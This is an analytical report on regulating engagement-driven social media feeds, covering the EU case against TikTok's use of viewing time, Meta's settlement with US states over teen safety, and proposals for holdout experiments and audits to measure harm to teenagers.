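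Outside tests support the claim that the feed can narrow quickly. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, describes research by Amnesty International in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Such a test shows what the feed recommends, but not how the videos affect viewers. Unhappy teenagers may watch more sad videos because they are unhappy, and some may find comfort in them. Officials said they had focused on mental health rather than radicalisation because the evidence was strongest there. I think there is a good case for requiring TikTok to reduce the risk, because the possible harm is serious and a working button would inconvenience users very little, but the size of the harm is still unknown.

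TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that "distort our platform's architecture", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. TikTok said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". This part of the dispute should be fairly easy to settle, since TikTok's logs would show how many diet videos people see in the week after they tap the button.

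Both companies' cases are still preliminary. As of mid-November, TikTok had not formally responded to the latest finding. By Világgazdaság's count, the Commission had accused the company of breaking EU rules five times without fining it.

### What would replace viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend content, make its controls easier to find and use, and test its algorithm regularly. This remedy would change what TikTok's recommender learns from and aims for, which breaks and time limits do not.

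Viewing time is hard to replace because every video played produces some. Most videos get no like, comment or tap on "not interested", and users don't click to choose videos in a feed that plays automatically. Without viewing time, TikTok would have much less information about someone who only watches. It could ask new users to pick topics and let them adjust the list later. It could also make more use of its surveys, although few people answer them.

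A ban could make those surveys less useful, because platforms predict most users' answers largely from behaviour such as viewing time. The Commission would have to decide whether TikTok may still use viewing time for these predictions. If it may not, its estimates of what users think will get worse, but if it may, viewing time will still influence the feed through a model labelled "satisfaction". One compromise would be to allow viewing time in such a model only where TikTok can show that it improves predictions of users' survey answers, and to test whether the resulting feed still leads to rabbit holes.

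Other behaviour could serve as a proxy for viewing time. In an invented example, likes have a correlation of 0.5 with viewing time, comments have a correlation of 0.4 with it, and likes and comments have a correlation of 0.2 with each other. The best combination of likes and comments would then have a correlation of 0.59 with viewing time, by the formula that Cunningham uses to estimate retentiveness. If comments were replaced with a record of whether the user stayed for the first three seconds, and this had a correlation of 0.8 with viewing time and 0.5 with likes, the best combination would reach 0.81. TikTok could then truthfully say that it no longer counted seconds, though its ranking would be much the same.

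A useful ban would therefore have to cover quick swipes, finished videos and repeat viewings, because they also reflect how long people watch. The recommender would then give more weight to likes and comments, which have their own faults, as Facebook found after 2018.

TikTok could still optimise its recommendations for viewing time even if no ranking model used it. For example, the company might test 50 sets of weights for likes, shares and follows, and release the one that kept people watching longest. To prevent this, the remedy would have to cover the measures that TikTok uses to approve new versions, as well as the ranking formula.

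Viewing data also has good uses. TikTok can't notice that a boy is on the app at 2 a.m., or that he has just watched 30 videos about loneliness, unless it records what he watches and when. The February and November findings are compatible if TikTok may use these records to detect risks but not to recommend more of the same. For example, it could let a long run of similar videos lower a topic's score but never raise it.

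Following users' explicit preferences won't protect everyone either. A girl with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more weight-loss videos. Showing them to her would satisfy her stated preference and, on a simple desire theory, serve her well, but it could still make her illness worse. The DSA's duty to reduce risks would still apply, so TikTok would need limits on repetition that don't depend on what she asks for.

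### Verifying the change

Under the DSA, the Commission can require a platform to explain how its recommender works and can inspect its algorithms and data. It could ask TikTok for the inputs to each model, the behaviour each model predicts, the weights and the results behind each release. Only these records would show directly whether viewing time still determines which version TikTok chooses. They are easy to misread, because a signal removed from one model can still affect the feed through another.

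A regulator could use test accounts to check whether viewing time still affects TikTok's recommendations, without relying on the company's description of its own system. It could set up two kinds of account with the same stated age, interests and likes. One would watch every diet video to the end, and the other would swipe past each one after two seconds. If viewing time no longer matters, both should get about the same share of diet videos. The test would also detect signals that stand in for viewing time, such as whether a user stayed for three seconds, because the accounts would differ on those too.

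Suppose that diet videos made up 6% of what the first kind of account saw and 2% of what the second kind saw. If the videos were independent, about 370 videos per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But videos in the same feed tend to be alike. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the regulator would need about 22 accounts of each kind, each watching 100 videos, for the same 80% chance. A national regulator could easily run a test of this size. It could repeat the test after tapping "not interested", and again a week later to see whether the effect had lasted.

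TikTok might recognise automated accounts and treat them differently, so the regulator should also use recordings from volunteers. It would need the company's records to determine whether TikTok had chosen its weights to maximise viewing time. Test accounts would not show this, because both kinds of account would get the same share of diet videos even if TikTok had done so.

Neither method would show whether users were better off. To find that out, TikTok would need a holdout group and measures such as sleep and mood. It should also compare how many people in each group see mostly diet or sadness videos for a week, because the average share could stay low while a few thousand teenagers saw little else. The Commission's remedy already includes regular testing, but a test of whether the algorithm still increases viewing time would meet that requirement without helping users. A final decision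 would therefore need to specify which outcomes to test.

Independent researchers could check such results if they had the data. Article 40 entitles them to a platform's publicly accessible data and lets vetted researchers request internal data to study systemic risks. Public data can show how many likes a diet video received, but not that one 14-year-old saw 60 such videos in an evening, so research on rabbit holes needs internal data or volunteers' own records. Researchers have had trouble getting even the public data. The Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over this in October 2025, and X's fine was partly for obstructing such access.

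### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Dittmer praises the DSA for addressing platform design but criticises its enforcement as slow. Because the process starts from the companies' own risk reports, regulators have to prove that a company has failed without first having set clear standards. She wants new legislation to set binding standards and make companies prove that they comply. One candidate is the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law expected to cover addictive design. On 16 November 2026, Dittmer still described it as forthcoming, so platforms have no duties under it yet.

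Clear standards would work well for autoplay and infinite scroll, which an inspector can see on a phone. They would work less well for ranking signals, because if a law named viewing time, companies would have a reason to find a substitute it didn't name. The law could instead set a standard for the results of ranking, such as how much a feed must change after someone taps "not interested", and require companies to publish the tests.

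## Meta's settlement with US states and proposals for auditing outcomes

The United States has no national regulator with the staff to examine recommender systems, as Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out in Hendrix's *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (2026), a recorded panel discussion. Much of the US pressure on engagement-driven design has therefore come from lawsuits.

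In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million in the first case of its kind to go to trial. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), and the companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. The verdict was about harm to one person, so it is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation trials and can't show how many other people the platforms have harmed.

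A much larger case went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, representing a wider group of states, alleged that Meta had made Instagram and Facebook addictive to children, had known the risks and had hidden them from the public. Meta denied this. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that the two sides settled on 26 August.

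### What Meta agreed to

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists 51 attorneys general in the coalition, from 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and puts Meta's payments at up to $17 billion over ten years. The payments in the agreement total $12.19 billion guaranteed and $17.21 billion at most, according to *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026). Some reports give about $18 billion, which includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026).

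Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day for the 29 states in the federal case, according to *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. The other members of the coalition need their own judgments before Meta pays them. Florida did not join and plans to go to trial.

| What the term governs | Main requirements for users under 18 |
|---|---|
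| Time | Two hours a day across Meta's apps; no access from midnight to 6 a.m.; pauses after 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Notifications | Muted from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with some exceptions |
| Features | No counts of likes or reactions; no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery; an option to turn autoplay off |
| Reports of harm | A response to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours |
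| Age checks | Limits on the share of teenagers whom Meta may mistake for adults |
| Ranking | An optional feed of posts from accounts the teenager follows, in chronological order |

Only a parent can relax the time limits or make like counts visible. However, videos of at least 22 minutes and messages don't count towards the two hours, and teenagers can still send messages during the night block. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the agreement but worried about ways round the parental controls.

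The limits will tighten if Snap, TikTok and YouTube come under equivalent rules. The night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and each Meta app would have its own one-hour limit within the two-hour total. About $5 billion of the money also depends on what these rivals do. Meta has a commercial interest in binding its competitors, but there is also a good argument for common rules, because people who left Instagram in the 2020 election study spent all of the freed time on other apps.

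The age checks have error limits. After one year, commercial checks may classify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. For checks that Meta builds itself, the limits are 7% and 14% after one year, and 5% and 10% after two. Meta's own checks could therefore classify up to 140 of every 1,000 users aged 16 or 17 as adults at the end of the first year, and those users would not get the teenage protections.

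### Time limits without a ranking rule

Most of these terms govern how long teenagers use the apps and what appears on the screen, and have little effect on how Meta's recommenders choose posts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* welcomes the default limits but describes the feed as "largely untouched". Meta must remind teenagers every 90 days that they can choose the chronological feed, unless they turn the reminders off. Infinite scroll stays, and none of the terms in the table would stop Meta from giving predicted viewing time more weight during the two hours a day that remain. The European Commission, by contrast, wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to recommend videos.

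The institute mainly objects that optional protections reach few people. Adoption of some safety tools was below 2%, according to internal Meta data from the litigation, and fewer than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision. Because only a supervising parent can relax the default limits, nearly all teenagers will keep the two-hour limit unless many more parents sign up. But low enrolment also means that parents' powers to require the chronological feed or turn off autoplay will go mostly unused.

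It isn't clear that the chronological feed would help many teenagers anyway. The institute notes that Meta has offered one in the EU for years without measurable evidence of better satisfaction or well-being among young people. This is only weak evidence against the feed, since a benefit to the few who choose it would hardly change the average. But the seven-week experiment with X's two feeds also found no detectable effect on well-being.

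The institute has also published a framework called *Designing Technology Remedies* with Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, and the Neely Center at the University of Southern California. It divides remedies into three types. Harm prevention changes how companies design and release products, harm mitigation helps users avoid or respond to bad experiences, and governance covers oversight, measurement and transparency. Under this scheme, Meta's default time limits are prevention, the optional feed and faster handling of reports are mitigation, and the auditor is governance. A remedy needs all three, because a limit meant to prevent harm may not work in practice, and measurement is needed to detect the failure.

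### Who measures the harm

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices will choose the auditor together. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents and can take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the audits last five years, although the settlement's framework runs for ten.

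This is far more access to Meta than outside researchers have ever had, and the auditor can help set the metrics as well as read them. The dispute is over what those metrics will cover. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the level of harm "cannot be what Meta says it is". He wants someone independent to measure what young people experience, and wants Meta to have "effectiveness obligations" that would require it to show better results than its earlier safety tools achieved.

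The attorneys general say the audits will do some of this. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) and the Georgia Consumer Protection Division (2026) both promise regular assessments of the implementation and efficacy of the new features. But "efficacy" could mean several things. Suppose that Meta turns on the night block for 1,000 teenagers who used to scroll through Instagram after midnight. With the block on, 900 of them stop scrolling there, of whom 500 move to another app, 200 stay up sending messages and 200 go to sleep. An auditor could honestly report that the block is on for 100% of the teenagers, that it keeps 90% of them off the feed, or that 20% of them go to sleep because of it.

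On the panel, the lawyer Matthew Lawrence said that, on a first reading, the agreement has the auditor check whether Meta takes the promised steps, not whether compulsive use falls. Cooper was a little more hopeful. She thought the terms neither require nor rule out measuring harm, and that much would depend on the work plan, which she expected the committee and the auditor to settle early on. She added that some provisions rely on Meta's own definitions of what is harmful.

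Meta has to give the auditor data on how the 60- and 90-minute pauses perform, with separate figures for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. Meta is presumed to comply if it assesses the pauses, considers changes, and either makes them or documents its reasons for not doing so. This usefully requires the company to look at the evidence, but doesn't require it to make the pauses work. Like OpenAI's figures on break reminders, the data would also need a comparison group.

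Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, defends the settlement as groundbreaking and says it will help parents manage how their children use the apps. Meta and the states told the court in their *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026) that the terms directly address the alleged violations and followed more than two years of talks, with technical experts on all sides. Georgia's release says the changes are more comprehensive than any a court had ordered before.

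The states' best defence of the settlement is probably that they could not have got more by other means. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, who criticises the settlement for relying on parents, said on Hendrix's panel that state legislatures would have obtained less, because technology companies argue that rules on feeds restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), for example, challenges California's restrictions on personalised feeds. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) observes that neither side in a voluntary settlement gets everything it wanted, but by settling the states also avoided the risk that the Supreme Court would reject their whole theory of the case.

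These arguments explain why the settlement contains so little about ranking. They are a weaker reason for omitting measures of well-being, because surveying teenagers about their sleep would not restrict what Meta publishes.

### From compliance to outcomes

In its 2025 report *Better Feeds*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute had already proposed a more direct approach. Platforms would disclose the signals their recommenders use and the metrics by which they judge their product teams. They would design their default feeds for long-term value to users instead of short-term engagement. They would also run long holdout experiments and publish the results. The institute has since written a model bill, also called Better Feeds. Cooper says the bill focuses on the metrics companies use to optimise their algorithms and leaves companies free to decide how to serve users' long-term interests. According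 to Cooper, this is partly to help the bill survive a First Amendment challenge, though no court has tested the approach.

Disclosing the metrics matters because they influence which changes a company releases. Suppose a team has three changes ready. Starting the next video sooner raises viewing time by 2% and the number of sessions that users regret by 3%. Demoting videos that people finish but rate poorly lowers viewing time by 1% and regretted sessions by 4%. Showing friends' posts first raises viewing time by 0.5% and lowers regretted sessions by 1%. The team will show friends' posts first whether executives judge it on viewing time or regretted sessions, but it will also start videos sooner if the measure is viewing time, and demote the poorly rated videos if the measure is regretted sessions.

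Disclosure alone is not enough, because a company could define long-term value as return visits over a year. It would then satisfy the wording of the proposal while still optimising for retention. To check the definition, someone has to compare the metric with outcomes outside the app.

Holdout experiments can do this, and they can also detect harm that builds up through many small changes, which separate tests of each change could miss. Suppose a company releases 40 changes in a year and each lowers well-being by 0.002 SD. A test of a single change would need about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting its effect. If the effects add up, the year's changes together lower well-being by 0.08 SD, and a test comparing the old feed with the new one would need only about 2,500 people in each group.

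### One holdout, from assignment to report

Suppose Meta's auditor wants to know whether a year of changes to Instagram's ranking has affected American teenagers. Before testing this, the auditor would publish a plan listing the outcomes, the subgroups, the length of the test and the smallest effect the test could reliably detect.

Meta would then select 200,000 teenagers at random, keep half of them on the current ranking for 12 months and give the other half each change as it comes out. It should assign people instead of accounts, so that nobody sees both versions. The settlement already requires Meta to link accounts that seem to belong to the same teenager, because the two-hour limit applies to all of them together. The sample should also include some accounts that Meta has classified as belonging to young adults, and a survey should ask these users their age, since teenagers who pass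 as adults get none of the protections and may differ from other teenagers.

Freezing the ranking for one group tests only the changes made during the year. If the feed was already bad for teenagers in January, both groups will suffer equally and the test will show no difference. The auditor could ask for a third group, whose feed ranks posts by predicted long-term value or by whatever alternative the auditor most wants to evaluate.

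At the start, the auditor would ask everyone about their sleep, mood, life satisfaction and contact with friends, and about which changes in themselves they would welcome. It would repeat the questions after three, six and 12 months by email or text, so that it also reached people who had left Instagram. When analysing the results, the auditor would keep everyone in the group to which Meta had assigned them, including those who had left.

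The public report might look like this. The figures are invented, for a case in which 8,000 people in each of the first two groups answer the surveys.

| Outcome after 12 months | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day on Instagram | 52 | 56 | +4 | ±0.4 |
| Nights a week with under seven hours' sleep | 2.30 | 2.38 | +0.08 | ±0.06 |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 7.10 | 7.08 | −0.02 | ±0.06 |
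| Share with very low well-being | 6.0% | 6.9% | +0.9 points | ±0.8 points |

A company that chose which results to publish could release only the first and third rows and truthfully say that people were using the app more, with no detectable change in life satisfaction. The last row would mean 9,000 more teenagers with very low well-being for every million users. That increase only just exceeds its margin of error, and when several outcomes are measured, one may do so by chance. The auditor should therefore look for the same result in the next holdout before treating it as established. In the meantime, Meta would have to say publicly which of the year's changes it suspected of causing the increase and what it intended to do about them.

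### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The main cost of a holdout is the revenue a company loses by withholding profitable changes. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $237 billion a year at that rate. If Meta withheld changes from 1% of its users, and those changes would have raised revenue from them by an average of 2.5% over the year, the holdout would cost about $59 million. A test on 100,000 teenagers would cost far less. Engineers would also have to keep the old ranking running while they replaced the models around it, but platforms already accept this nuisance for their own long tests.

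A more serious drawback is that some users would miss improvements. Safety fixes should therefore go to everyone, and the auditor should stop the test early if one group is clearly doing worse. But a company could shrink the difference between the groups by calling ordinary changes safety fixes, so the auditor would have to decide which changes qualify.

Privacy is harder to protect, because the test links teenagers' answers about sleep and depression to records of what they watched. The auditor could keep the survey answers and receive usage data under random codes, so that Meta never saw who had said what. The auditor could also publish only group averages, leave out very small subgroups and delete the links afterwards. Researchers would need consent from teenagers and their parents. Families who agree may be more trusting or less troubled than those who refuse, so requiring consent could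 make the sample less representative.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing outcomes than to publishing the ranking formula. A competitor would learn very little about Instagram's ranking from how many nights of short sleep its users average, but spammers could use the exact weights to push their posts up the feed. A reasonable compromise would be to give the auditor the weights and publish a list of signals, the metrics used to judge teams and the results of holdouts.

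The settlement gives the public less than this. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. According to Hunton's summary, the public will get executive summaries. Meta has also talked about donating data to a research foundation, but Cooper could not find that commitment in the agreement. A law requiring fuller publication might face another First Amendment objection. Jain explained that companies argue compulsory transparency forces them to speak.

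### Selective reporting and spillovers

Facebook's history is a strong argument for publishing holdout results whatever they show. The public learned of its 2018 holdout survey on well-being only from leaked documents, even though the null result would have helped the company's defence. Project Mercury became public only through a lawsuit. If Meta had registered both studies in advance and promised to publish them, outsiders could have judged whether Project Mercury's method was as flawed as the company says.

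Registration prevents a company from dropping an unwelcome outcome, but the company could still design a test too small to find anything, so the plan should state the smallest effect the test can detect. A company could also hold back its most aggressive changes until the test was over. Starting a new holdout every three months would make this difficult, because a test would always be running.

Spillovers between users are the hardest problem. If the new ranking rewards spiteful comments, teenagers on the old ranking will still read the ones that their friends on the new ranking have learned to write. This will make the two groups more alike, so the test will underestimate the harm, as Facebook's 2018 holdout may have done.

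Meta could reduce the problem by assigning whole towns to one ranking or the other, since most teenagers' friends live nearby. Such a test needs more people, because teenagers in the same town resemble one another. If 100 in each town answer and their answers have a correlation of 0.02, the standard formula multiplies the required number of respondents by

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 = 2.98,

or about three. A large platform could manage that. But national publishers and celebrities would still adapt to the ranking that most of the country uses, and no division by town would show what they would post if everyone's feed changed.

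The settlement's deadlines leave time for such a test. PPC Land reports that Meta has about six months from 27 August 2026 to make the main product changes. Meta could introduce the daily limit and the night block town by town in random order, while the auditor asked teenagers in every town how they were sleeping and which other apps they were using. Every teenager in the participating states must have the limits after the deadline, so the comparison would last a few months at most. The auditor couldn't learn much about life satisfaction in that time, but could find out whether teenagers locked out of Instagram at midnight go to sleep or open TikTok.
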